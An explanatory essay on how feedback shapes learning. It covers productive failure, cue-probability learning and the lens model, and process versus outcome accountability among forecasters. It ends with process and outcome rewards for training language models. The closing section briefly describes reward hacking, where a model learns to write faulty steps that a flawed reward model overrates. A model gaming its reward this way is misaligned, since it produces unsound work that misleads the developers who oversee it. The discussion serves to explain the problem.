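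The idea became a standard part of textbooks on motor learning, but *Meta-Analysis of the Reduced Relative Feedback Frequency Effect on Motor Learning and Performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2022) pooled the experiments and did not find convincing evidence of a general benefit. Any average advantage on later tests appeared small, and allowing for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones) left the estimate too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

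Publication bias can greatly exaggerate effects in a field of small experiments. With 15 people in each group, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.75 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 and journals published only significant results in its favour, every published experiment would overstate it more than threefold.

Even if less feedback did help with movements, it might not help with equations. A person moving a lever can feel the movement, but a student can judge a solution only by knowing how to check it. A student who can put *x* = 8 back into the equation above and see that both sides equal 34 has little need for a tutor to say whether the answer is right, but one who can't may keep making the same mistake.

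### Struggling before the lesson

All these methods start with a lot of help and gradually reduce it. Manu Kapur has argued for the opposite order, where students first try a problem they don't yet know how to solve and then get a lesson. Kapur calls this productive failure because students usually fail to find the standard solution but may learn more from the lesson as a result.

In *Productive Failure in Learning the Concept of Variance* (2012), Kapur taught ninth-graders how to measure the spread of a set of numbers. Some had to invent their own measure before learning the standard one, and they came up with a variety of ideas but not the right formula. The others had the lesson first and then practised. On the test, the two groups did the calculations about equally well, but the students who had struggled first did better on conceptual questions and unfamiliar problems.

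*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) collected 166 comparisons from 53 studies. On average, students who tried problems before being taught did better than students who were taught first, by 0.36 standard deviations overall and by 0.58 in studies that closely followed Kapur's design. For children in second to fifth grade, the results favoured teaching first. Correcting for publication bias raised the estimate to 0.87, but this figure is hard to trust because such corrections normally lower an effect.

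Critics, many of them cognitive load researchers, object that the groups in these studies often differed in more than whether problem solving or teaching came first. In Kapur's design, the teacher compares the students' failed attempts with the standard solution, while students who are taught first may get a lesson without that discussion. In *Knowing What You Don't Know Makes Failure Productive*, Loibl and Rummel (2014) tested the effects of order and discussion separately. Students gained more conceptual knowledge from lessons that compared typical student solutions with the correct one. Struggling first made students more aware that they were missing something, but that awareness alone was not enough to improve their conceptual knowledge.

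Renkl and colleagues describe an older study with a similar weakness. Students who tried compound interest problems before seeing matching examples learned more than students who only read examples. But the second group solved no problems during the lesson, so the first group's advantage could have come from practice as easily as from trying the problems before seeing the examples.

Teaching first can work better than problem-solving first when the materials are the same. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) found this in *Problem-Solving or Explicit Instruction*, where primary-school children learning about energy efficiency did better when the explanation came first. Große's experiment also included pupils who had the same kinds of material in different orders. Those who saw an example before each problem scored 2.0 out of 4 on translating situations into equations, while those who tried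 the problem first scored 1.5.

Neither experiment fully tests productive failure. Große's pupils, for instance, had no teacher to discuss their attempts with them. But the experiments make it unlikely that struggling first is useful regardless of what follows. The case is much stronger for Kapur's whole design, which includes a carefully chosen problem and a discussion of failed attempts, at least for older students learning a concept.

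### The assistance dilemma

In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007), Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the problem of deciding how much help to give the "assistance dilemma". A tutor who gives too much help does the thinking for the student, and one who gives too little leaves the student stuck. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which step-by-step help from a language model raised accuracy during the lesson but made weaker learners dependent on it, and another in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions on giving answers when they had the chance.

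Adaptive fading eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide what counts as understanding and how much evidence of it is enough. With the logic tutor's probabilities, a single error cuts an estimate of 75% to 30%, so a tutor that restored help whenever the estimate fell below 50% would restore it after one error. A tutor that waited for more errors would leave some students struggling for longer. Reviews advise keeping a final hint that gives the answer, for students who are really stuck, but the LISP tutor's designers and many others have had to decide for themselves when to offer it.

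The right amount of guidance also depends on what the student is supposed to learn. *Different Goals Imply Different Methods* (Koedinger, Rau and McLaughlin, 2023) distinguishes remembering a fact word for word, picking up a pattern or skill, and making sense of a general principle. These goals involve different learning processes, and a method that works well for one may do worse than its opposite for another. A student who needs to solve equations quickly may learn best from worked examples whose steps are gradually removed, while one who needs to understand why variance is a good measure of spread may benefit from trying to invent a measure first. Nobody has yet found a general rule for deciding, before a lesson, how much help to withhold.

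## Learning to predict from unreliable cues

In many decisions, unlike in algebra, a correct method applied without slips can still give the wrong answer. A doctor can weigh every symptom sensibly and be wrong about a patient, while a careless colleague happens to be right. Psychologists have studied a simplified version of this problem since the 1950s under the name multiple-cue probability learning. Holzworth's (1999) *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* lists 315 publications on this and closely related tasks.

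Todd and Hammond's 1965 experiment, which Holzworth summarises, is typical. Students looked at cards that each showed a circle, a line across it and a pointer on its edge. They had to estimate a number on the back of the card from the size of the circle and the positions of the line and the pointer. In tasks like this, some cues predict the answer better than others, and researchers usually add random variation so that all the cues together don't fully determine the answer. People make predictions for a hundred trials or more.

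Answer feedback here means seeing the true number after each prediction. The main alternative is cognitive feedback. After a block of trials, the researcher works out statistically how much weight the person gave each cue, and shows the person these weights beside the ones the cues should have had. A student might learn, for example, that they relied mostly on the circle when the pointer was twice as useful. Cognitive feedback is a form of step feedback because it concerns the method, but it covers many predictions at once.

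### The lens model

Psychologists analyse these tasks with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. The cues are like a lens between the person and something the person can't observe directly. On one side, a weighted sum of the cues approximates the true value. On the other, a different weighted sum approximates the person's predictions. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two sides:

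*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

Every term is a correlation, where 1 means that two things rise and fall together perfectly. The table shows figures from a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, in which 57 people made predictions from three cues over 200 trials. It also shows the averages that Karelaia and Hogarth found across 259 tasks from 78 papers.

| Term | Correlation between | Peterson and colleagues | Average of 259 tasks |
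|---|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ (achievement) | the person's predictions and the true values | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| *R*ₑ (predictability) | the true values and the weighted sum of cues that fits them best | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| *R*ₛ (consistency) | the person's predictions and the weighted sum of cues that fits them best | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| *G* (matching) | the two weighted sums | about 0.98 | 0.81 |
| *C* | what the two weighted sums leave unexplained | assumed to be 0 | 0.05 |

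*C* is above zero when people use something that the weighted sums leave out, such as a cue the researcher didn't record. If the unexplained part is random noise, nobody can predict it, so *C* and the second half of the equation are both about zero.

With *C* at zero, Peterson and colleagues' figures give *G* = 0.73 / (0.83 × 0.90), or about 0.98. They also reported a correlation of 0.85 between people's predictions and the best possible ones. This correlation should equal *G* × *R*ₛ, which puts *G* nearer 0.94. Rounding and averaging could explain the gap. So people had learned nearly the right rule, giving the three cues weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21 when the best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

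The best anyone could have done on this task with a weighted sum was 0.83, and people fell 0.10 short. If they had applied their own slightly wrong weights with perfect consistency, they would have reached 0.98 × 0.83 = 0.81. If they had known the perfect weights but applied them as inconsistently as they did their own, they would have reached only 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.75. Most of the loss came from applying the rule inconsistently, for instance by predicting 60 from a set of cues early on and 66 from the same cues later. Even with the lower estimate of *G*, inconsistency accounts for more of the loss than wrong weights do.

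Kenneth Hammond and David Summers argued in 1972 that people who do badly at predicting from unreliable cues often lack "cognitive control" over using the rule, rather than knowledge of it. The average figures are consistent with this, though they also show imperfect knowledge. According to Karelaia and Hogarth, a formula that applied each person's own weights consistently would have reached an average achievement of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves.

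### When seeing the answer does harm

Todd and Hammond gave some of their 72 students answer feedback, some cognitive feedback and some both. Cognitive feedback worked better than answer feedback, and adding answer feedback to it brought no further improvement.

In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane gave 30 undergraduates the true value after every trial (answer feedback), information about the properties of the task, or both. Holzworth reports that answer feedback was unnecessary for improvement and impeded performance. This seems odd at first, because students who got both could have ignored the true values. The sample was small, so the result is better evidence that answer feedback can do harm than of the size of the effect.

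A plausible explanation is that people correct mistakes they haven't made. Suppose a student who knows the right weights predicts 60, and the true value is 52. The student concludes that the weights were wrong and relies less on the cue that raised the prediction. After the next surprise, the student changes the weights again. The weights may stay close to the right ones on average, so *G* hardly falls, but the repeated changes lower *R*ₛ.

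Some related experiments fit this explanation. Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) trained 96 high-school students to predict from a single cue and then stopped giving them feedback. The students' predictions began to follow the cue more closely, a result other researchers had repeatedly found. However, Brehmer and Lindberg attributed the change to students responding more strongly to the cue, which isn't quite the same as wavering less.

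People still learn from answers. In another experiment by Peterson and colleagues, 29 nurses saw the true value after every trial and ranked three cues in the right order within the first 20 trials. Halfway through the 200 trials, the researchers swapped the weights of the best and worst cues. The nurses learned the new order more slowly, getting it right in the third block of 20 trials after the swap, but someone who knew only the original weights and never saw a true value could not have noticed the change.

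Answer feedback may also work better for people who have already learned how to use it. In a study of only 16 people (Steinmann, 1974), those who had received cognitive feedback later made better use of answer feedback.

### Which part of cognitive feedback helps

Cognitive feedback combines three kinds of information. *Task information* describes the task, such as how much weight each cue should have. *Cognitive information* describes the learner's own judgments, such as how much weight they have been giving each cue. The third kind describes how well the learner's judgments match the task.

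Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, separated these kinds of feedback in an experiment where 133 undergraduates predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback, or none, and made the predictions again. All the groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback. Students who received only information about their own judgments did no better than the group without feedback, and adding this information to task information did not help further.

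Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 students and again found that people needed task information to improve. It made little difference whether they saw the feedback as numbers or graphs.

Two older studies had similar results. In Newton (1965), people predicted school grades from four cues without seeing the true grades. They improved only when their feedback included how closely each cue was related to grades. In Nystedt and Magnusson (1973), 12 experienced students judged other students' achievement from five test results. They did considerably better when they knew how useful each test was, but information about how they were weighting the tests didn't help further.

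The useful part of cognitive feedback, the task information, doesn't respond to anything the learner did. A researcher could tell someone before the first trial that the pointer should get twice the weight of the circle. In Steinmann's study, four people did get statistical information about the task in advance, and they gained in both knowledge and consistency compared with those who got answer feedback. So task information is closer to a worked example than to a teacher's comment on a pupil's working. Experiments like Todd and Hammond's mainly show that telling people the rule works better than leaving them to discover it from noisy answers, and are much weaker evidence that judging the learner's method helps.

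But the description of the rule has to be good. In a 1970 experiment by Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher, 96 undergraduates tried to predict another person's judgments about the growth of underdeveloped countries. Students who first saw a statistical analysis of that person's judgments learned to predict them fairly accurately. Students who saw the person's own account of how they judged did significantly worse, possibly because people don't know very well how they weigh cues.

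The pooled data broadly agree with Balzer's results. In tasks where people had a chance to learn, Karelaia and Hogarth found that achievement rose by an average of 0.18 between early and late performance, from about 0.41. After they allowed for other differences between the tasks, task information raised *G* × *R*ₛ, the part of performance that depends on the person, by about 0.1. They found no evidence that answer feedback or information about the learner's own weights helped.

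This calls for caution because task information didn't reliably increase achievement itself in the same analysis. Only ten tasks had no feedback, so it is also hard to tell whether answer feedback is better than none. Karelaia and Hogarth use "cognitive feedback" only for information about the learner's own weights, so their conclusion that it doesn't help is compatible with Todd and Hammond, whose version included the correct weights.

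### Yes-or-no cues

Added feedback gave no advantage in the largest of these experiments. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), 972 students predicted whether an arrow would point left or right. The cues were a figure's shape (square or triangle) and the direction of the bars it was made of (vertical or horizontal). Only one cue was useful in one version of the task, and both were useful in the other.

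Every student saw the correct arrow after each of the 300 trials. Most also got a message every 10 or 20 trials. The message gave the correct weights for the cues, the weights the student had been using, both sets of weights, or the percentage of correct predictions.

None of the messages systematically improved accuracy. Over the last hundred trials of the version with one useful cue, students without messages were right 74% of the time, and the groups with messages averaged 70% to 77%. In the other version, students were right 71% of the time without messages and 66% to 72% with them. There was room for improvement, because a student who always followed the better cue would have been right about 80% of the time in either version. Castellan concluded that messages about weights made performance worse, but that conclusion was about how strongly students' choices followed the cues. Most of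 those differences faded with practice.

Two-thirds of the groups who saw weights saw the correct ones, but this task information didn't help, probably because the messages left out something essential. A student who read that shape had a weight of 0.36 and direction a weight of 0.60 would know to pay more attention to the bars, but not whether vertical bars go with a left arrow or a right one.

Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, tested this explanation in three experiments and found that added feedback can help with yes-or-no cues if it lets people work out which way each cue points. People have no default assumption about what a square or a triangle predicts, but they probably need less help with numerical cues. Experiments by Berndt Brehmer suggest that people first assume that more of the cue means a higher number, which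 is often right.

Newell and colleagues also found that people used this information to add the cues together, even though the task didn't follow such a simple rule. Feedback about a method can therefore improve predictions while leaving the learner with a wrong idea of how the task works.

Castellan describes an earlier experiment by Hammond with a similar lesson. The relation between cue and outcome was curved, and a graph or a description in words helped people, but a correlation-based number for the strength of the relation didn't. In both cases, people needed to know how to use a cue as well as how important it was.

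### One outcome and many

Suppose the true values in a task have a standard deviation of 10, and the cues predict them as well as they did for Peterson and colleagues. The cues then account for 0.83², or 69%, of the variance, and the rest is noise with a standard deviation of about 5.6. Someone who predicts 60 and then learns that the true value is 52 may still have made the best prediction the cues allowed.

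A second person in this example makes predictions that are always 3 points away from the best ones, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this person's prediction will be closer to the true value than the best prediction is on 39% of trials. Judging by a single outcome is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss for identifying the better decision, and a manager who holds people accountable for single outcomes will punish many good decisions.

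Knowing that chance is involved doesn't seem to stop people from overreacting. In two experiments from 1975, Brehmer and two colleagues told some people that the task was probabilistic. Those people performed no better than the others and changed their ideas about the rule just as often.

Careful thinking may even make people worse at predicting from unreliable cues. Timothy Earle's 1973 dissertation compared people told to reason slowly, with paper and pencil, with people told to go by their first impressions. The careful group did better when the cue predicted the outcome perfectly, but the impressionistic group did better when the correlation was 0.95. Even with so little noise, someone calculating an exact rule will keep finding trials that don't fit it.

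Researchers disagree about how much noise hurts learning. Uhl (1966) gave people 360 trials and varied how much of the outcome the cues explained, from none to all of it. The more the cues explained, the better people learned to use them. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) added errors to the feedback and found that people did worse mainly because they applied their rule less consistently. But across the 259 tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, predictability was almost unrelated to how well people matched the rule or how consistently they applied it. Those tasks differed in many other ways, which could hide an effect, and few were as noisy as Uhl's worst conditions. In the field studies alone, people were more consistent when the task was more predictable.

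Little and Lewandowsky (2009) found that partly random feedback made people more sensitive to which features of an object tend to occur together, perhaps because no simple rule let them stop looking.

But noise can't be the only reason answer feedback does badly. Adelman (1981) found that even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, people did better with cognitive feedback than with answer feedback if the content of the task gave no clue to the rule. Learners face the same credit assignment problem with cues as with steps. With three cues, a single true value gives one equation with three unknown weights. Someone who knew that the rule was a weighted sum could find the weights from three suitable trials, but only by solving simultaneous equations, which people don't do in their heads.

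Averaging over more trials reduces the noise. When the two people above are compared on average squared error, the worse predictor has the lower average 39% of the time after one trial, 20% after 10, 9% after 25 and less than 1% after 100. The real difference between them stays the same, while the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

Castellan used the same rule to compare messages about recent trials with messages about all trials so far. A student whose true accuracy stays at 70% will often see 60% or 80% in a message based on 20 trials, but will rarely see a figure outside 65% to 75% in a message based on 200. Castellan suspected that students who got only the recent figures did poorly because those figures varied so much. This doesn't explain everything, because students who got only the steadier figures for all trials were also less accurate than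 students who got both or neither.

Averaging helps only if the learner keeps to one rule long enough to collect a fair sample. A student who changes the weights after every miss never has 25 trials with the same rule. Even a reliable average doesn't show which weight to change. A model in training may make far more attempts than any of these students, and so average away more noise, but averaging removes only the errors that cancel out. It won't expose a faulty rule that happens to work on nearly all the exercises.

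## Forecasters judged on their reasoning or their accuracy

When results depend partly on luck, as they do in predictions from unreliable cues, judging people on how they decide may seem fairer. Psychologists call this process accountability. People expect to have to justify how they reached a decision, whereas under outcome accountability they answer only for the result.

Accountability differs from feedback because it gives people a reason to work in a particular way before they start. In a typical experiment, participants hear at the start that a researcher will ask them to explain their reasoning, which may make them think harder even if nobody comments on their explanation. People can also have both answer feedback and process accountability, as when an employee sees every result but gets a bonus only for following the correct procedure. So experiments on accountability are better evidence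 about how people respond to incentives than about what they learn from comments on their steps or answers.

### Early experiments favoured process accountability

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to stop people from putting more money into a losing project. People became less committed to the project when they had to justify how they decided, and tended to become more committed when they were judged on the results. But Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could and found neither effect. A second attempt, with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, also found neither.

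In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported that process accountability improved people's judgments about the attitudes of others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that the improvement did not extend to overall accuracy. In one experiment, participants were better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. In the other, they were better at telling true cases from false ones. They also used irrelevant information more often.

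Other experiments suggested that outcome accountability makes people's judgments worse. De Langhe's *Contingencies* describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes and two colleagues in which people guessed from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The researchers told participants that they would be right 70% of the time if they guessed "honours" whenever at least two grades were A. Participants paid for accuracy departed from this rule more often than the control group and were right less often. They may have been looking for a better rule, as people do when they learn from unreliable cues and keep trying to explain their errors.

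Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that the laboratory results apply to workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what the researcher considered good reasoning, so it was safest to think carefully and prepare for any objection. Employees usually know which procedure their manager wants and can simply follow it. Tetlock similarly told Beck (2017) that accountability helps when people respect their audience but don't know its views, and that otherwise they may just conform. Participants may also have felt more respected when a researcher wanted to hear their reasoning than when they could only earn a bonus for accuracy.

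### Simple and complex tasks

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked whether process accountability helps with every kind of judgment. In their first study, participants predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly people. The phones were blue or red, tall or wide, and had four or five buttons. After each prediction, participants saw how popular the phone supposedly was, so everyone got answer feedback. The groups differed only in whether they expected to be held accountable for their reasoning or their accuracy.

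For some participants, each feature had a fixed effect on a phone's popularity. In a made-up example, blue might add 10 points and a tall shape 20. For the others, only combinations of features mattered. Tall phones might be popular only in blue, and wide phones only in red. Neither colour nor shape then predicts popularity on its own, so a learner has to remember which combinations did well.

Process accountability led to better predictions when each feature had its own effect, but it had no advantage when only combinations mattered. De Langhe and colleagues think that having to justify their reasoning makes people work harder at finding a rule for each feature, but doesn't improve their memory for whole phones. Patil and colleagues describe outcome accountability as better on complex tasks, but De Langhe and colleagues report only that the advantage of process accountability disappeared.

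Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability. Participants estimated how poisonous various bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. At the end of practice, this group's typical error on a scale from 0 to 50 was 5.5 when features worked in combination, compared with 5.1 for the control group. When each feature had its own effect, the errors were 5.3 and 5.0. Having to explain the estimates made no reliable difference in either case.

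This suggests that in de Langhe and colleagues' simple tasks, outcome accountability may have hurt performance, and process accountability may not have improved it. But all of Hoffmann and colleagues' participants earned money for accuracy, so even the control group was partly accountable for outcomes.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found almost no overall difference in performance between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability did better on simple tasks (*d* = 0.96) and outcome accountability on complex ones (*d* = 0.48), but the sorting of tasks into simple and complex is doubtful. Sharon and colleagues rated thinking of ideas for new products as the simplest task, and counted the phone study as complex even though it included a simple version. They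 also list the same group sizes for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a mistake. Results varied so much within each category that neither average is a good guide to a particular task.

### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed people through ten months of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Participants gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could change their forecasts until each question closed.

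Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. In the hybrid group, process and accuracy counted equally. About two-thirds of the forecasters worked in teams, which didn't noticeably change the effects of accountability. Everyone first took a 90-minute course in ten guidelines, such as checking how often similar events had happened before and reviewing past mistakes. A control group with no accountability answered the same questions, but its members had no training and came from a separate pool who had joined after media coverage of the tournament.

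The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, as questions closed. The process group received a process score once a month. Its members also learned how each question turned out, but they didn't get their accuracy scores until the season ended.

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it measured activity. Chang and colleagues searched three earlier years of the tournament for habits associated with accuracy and chose four measures: the number of forecasts people made per question, links they included in their explanations, news stories they clicked on, and explanations they marked as particularly useful. Forecasters on teams had a few extra measures. Participants knew roughly how the scoring worked but not which habits counted, which made the score harder to game.

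The other half of the score came from forecasters outside the experiment, who read the explanations without seeing the author's name or probability. About 11 of them rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how useful it was and how well it applied the guidelines. Nobody checked every step of the argument, the way a computer tutor can in algebra. The score rewarded habits that good forecasters tended to have and explanations that other forecasters liked.

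### Accuracy in each group

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the possible answers. If someone says an event is 75% likely and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

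The table gives the score for each group's average forecast. The last column converts that score into the probability someone would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

| Group | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process accountability | 0.330 | 59% |
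| No accountability (separate pool, untrained) | 0.411 | 55% |

The difference between outcome and process accountability was small (*d* = 0.23) but statistically reliable. The control group did much worse than the other groups, but Chang and colleagues warn that it was not well matched with them. Its members also got no feedback, so they may have lost interest.

Lack of training probably doesn't explain the control group's poor score, because another outcome group without the training scored 0.269, about the same as the trained group. Experiments in earlier years had found that the training improved accuracy, but if it added nothing this time, a process score that rewarded people for applying it was unlikely to add much either.

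Among individual forecasters, the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on the earliest questions, but the process group fell behind over the season. In Chang and colleagues' model, the gap reached about 0.04 points by the end, though the season average was only 0.018 and barely significant. Individuals in the hybrid group kept up with the outcome group throughout.

One would expect a growing gap if the outcome group was learning more from its results. But about 85% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 80% of the process group. If the process group lost more of its good forecasters, that could explain some of the gap.

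### Explanations that helped other people

Process accountability did make forecasters' explanations more useful to others. Outside forecasters who read an explanation from the process group changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group.

The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, illustrates this with a question about whether there would be an official no-fly zone over any part of Syria. A forecaster who puts the chance at 15% lists reasons such as Russian opposition and an estimated cost of $1 billion a month. A reader then changes their own forecast from 30% to 15%. The event didn't happen, so the reader's Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.045.

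About 85% of the changes readers made to their forecasts improved accuracy, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the explanation. For every 1,000 readings, the process group's explanations therefore led to roughly 90 better forecasts and the outcome group's to roughly 70.

Readers also rated the process group's explanations as more useful, largely because they were longer and drew on more of the guidelines. More accurate forecasters tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.27, so a judge who relied on the ratings would often have picked the less accurate forecaster.

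### Did the guidelines stop people from exploring?

Chang and colleagues suggest that the process group stuck to the guidelines while the outcome group was free to try other methods and keep the ones that worked. They cite a flight-simulation experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed. But they didn't test the idea directly in their own study, because they didn't measure how many different methods people tried.

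The hybrid group's results make this explanation less convincing. Half of its score depended on the same process measures, yet its members were about as accurate as people in the outcome group, though their average forecast was slightly worse. A simpler explanation is that the process group had nothing to gain from accuracy and put its effort into what counted toward its score, such as writing long explanations. In all three groups, people who reported using more of the guidelines were more accurate, so the guidelines themselves probably did little harm.

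*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) provides better evidence that people follow a stated rule too closely when they have to justify their process. In a prediction task with unreliable cues, process accountability encouraged people to stick to the rules too much, while outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far. Which mistake does more harm depends partly on how good the rule is. In the honours experiment the rule was good, so people who strayed from it did worse.

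Process accountability may encourage exploration when there is no fixed rule to follow. In *What I do or how I do it* (2021), business students ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, colour, price and recipe, then saw their profit. A letter from the previous manager described settings that earned about 90 units of an invented currency, but the manager had never tried another location. Some students expected to justify their strategy to a researcher, some their profit, some both, and some neither.

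At any point in the game, students who had to justify their profit were about 1.5 times as likely to stop exploring as those who didn't. Students who had to justify their strategy were about 60% as likely to stop as those who didn't. They had no list of approved methods to follow, so trying several options was probably easier to defend than copying the manager.

Fixed guidelines could therefore limit exploration even if process accountability in general doesn't. Whether they did so in the tournament is still a guess.

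Chang and colleagues also warn that a weak process standard could have produced the same result. Their guidelines may have been too vague or wrong, and the feedback may have come too slowly. They had only one chance to design each kind of accountability, and they didn't give forecasters individual advice on how to apply each guideline.

A sample letter to the process group, included in the supplement, begins by saying that the researchers will judge "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", and then describes the process score. If the whole group received this sentence, some members may have misunderstood what they were supposed to do.

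### When the judge's standard is incomplete

Chang and colleagues had three years of evidence for their process score, more than most employers have for their procedures, but it could capture only part of what makes a forecast good. If a forecaster realises that a government is bluffing, this insight improves the accuracy score but doesn't add to the number of links or clicks, and raters who don't see its importance may give the explanation an average mark.

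Habits that correlate with accuracy may also become less informative once they earn points. Forecasters who were curious about Ukraine probably clicked on more news stories, but rewarding clicks doesn't make people curious. Keeping the exact measures secret only reduces this problem, because people can still guess that the researchers reward visible effort.

If the standard for judging forecasters' reasoning omits an important skill, the resulting errors don't average out over many forecasts the way bad luck does. Forecasters judged only on their process have little reason to develop that skill, and the judge can't tell from the process scores that anything is wrong.

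An incomplete account of good reasoning can still be useful as advice. The Rotterdam School of Management describes an experiment in which people decided how much to invest, some with a diagram of how their decisions would affect performance. The diagram improved decisions even when the true relationships were more complicated than it showed. But the researchers judged participants on their investment or the quality of their reasoning, so someone who noticed a flaw in the diagram was free to depart from it.

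In the tournament, hybrid accountability, which based half the score on accuracy, limited the harm from an incomplete standard. It closed about 60% of the gap between the process and outcome groups' average forecasts and kept about 70% of the process group's advantage in persuading readers. Judges could score accuracy because every question eventually had a clear answer. When nobody can find out the right answer, a judge can't score accuracy and has no easy way to discover what the standard has missed.

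## Language models trained on steps or on answers

In the forecasting tournament, people scored half on process and half on accuracy made better forecasts than people scored on process alone. Developers can combine the two in the same way when they train a language model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use a simple version for mathematics problems:

*R*(outcome) = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, otherwise 0

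*R*(process) = number of correct steps / total number of steps

*R*(mixed) = *λ* × *R*(process) + (1 − *λ*) × *R*(outcome)

The weight *λ* runs from 0 (pure outcome supervision) to 1 (pure process supervision). The model that correctly wrote that the blank equals 3 + 9 but then wrote 13 gets an outcome reward of 0 and a process reward of 0.5, so with *λ* at 0.5 its mixed reward is 0.25.

Partial credit has a drawback, because one false step can ruin a whole solution. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step solution in which each step has a 99% chance of being correct. On average 99 steps are correct, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37%.

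One remedy is to multiply the step scores instead of averaging them, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* does. Suppose one solution has nine steps that are each 99% likely to be right and a tenth that is 30% likely to be right, while another has ten steps that are each 90% likely to be right. The first has the higher average (0.92 against 0.90), but the second has the higher product (0.35 against 0.27) and is more likely to be correct throughout.

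### Where step scores come from

A step of ordinary reasoning usually has no answer key, so developers train a process reward model on steps that already have labels.

People can label the steps. Uesato and colleagues had annotators read a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. It picked solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, since the reward model must have missed a mistake in each.

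A cheaper method needs only an answer key. Software takes a solution up to a given step and has a language model finish it many times. The step's label is the percentage of completions that reach the correct answer, so 12 correct completions out of 16 give a label of 75%. Human labels, by contrast, are normally 0 or 1, as *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) notes.

These percentages can mislead. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model can reach the right answer from an incorrect step. If a model writes 3 + 9 = 13 but usually notices and corrects the slip, the false line gets a high label. A sound but unusual first step may get a low label because the model can't continue from it. Labels from completions are answer feedback assigned to individual steps, and they depend on which model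 does the completing.

Success rates can still make good rewards if the developer rewards the change in the rate rather than the rate itself. Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding the change leads to the best policy, while rewarding the rate may not. Suppose a model's chance of success starts at 50%, then goes to 70%, 60% and finally 100%. The changes are +20, −10 and +40, which add up to 50, the final result minus the starting chance. A filler line that leaves the chance at 60% adds nothing to this total, but would earn another 60 points if the developer rewarded the rate itself.

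### Choosing a solution or training on the scores

The simplest use of a process reward model is to have a language model write, say, 100 solutions to a problem and submit the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards to update it.

Mistakes in a process reward model's scores do much more damage in training than in choosing between solutions. Suppose the process reward model overrates a kind of faulty step that the language model rarely writes. If a developer only uses the scores to pick from 100 solutions, this will occasionally lead to a bad choice. In training, each faulty step earns a high reward, so the language model writes such steps more often and is rewarded for them more often. Researchers call this reward hacking. A process reward model that chooses solutions well may therefore still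 be a poor source of rewards.

### The first comparison, in 2022

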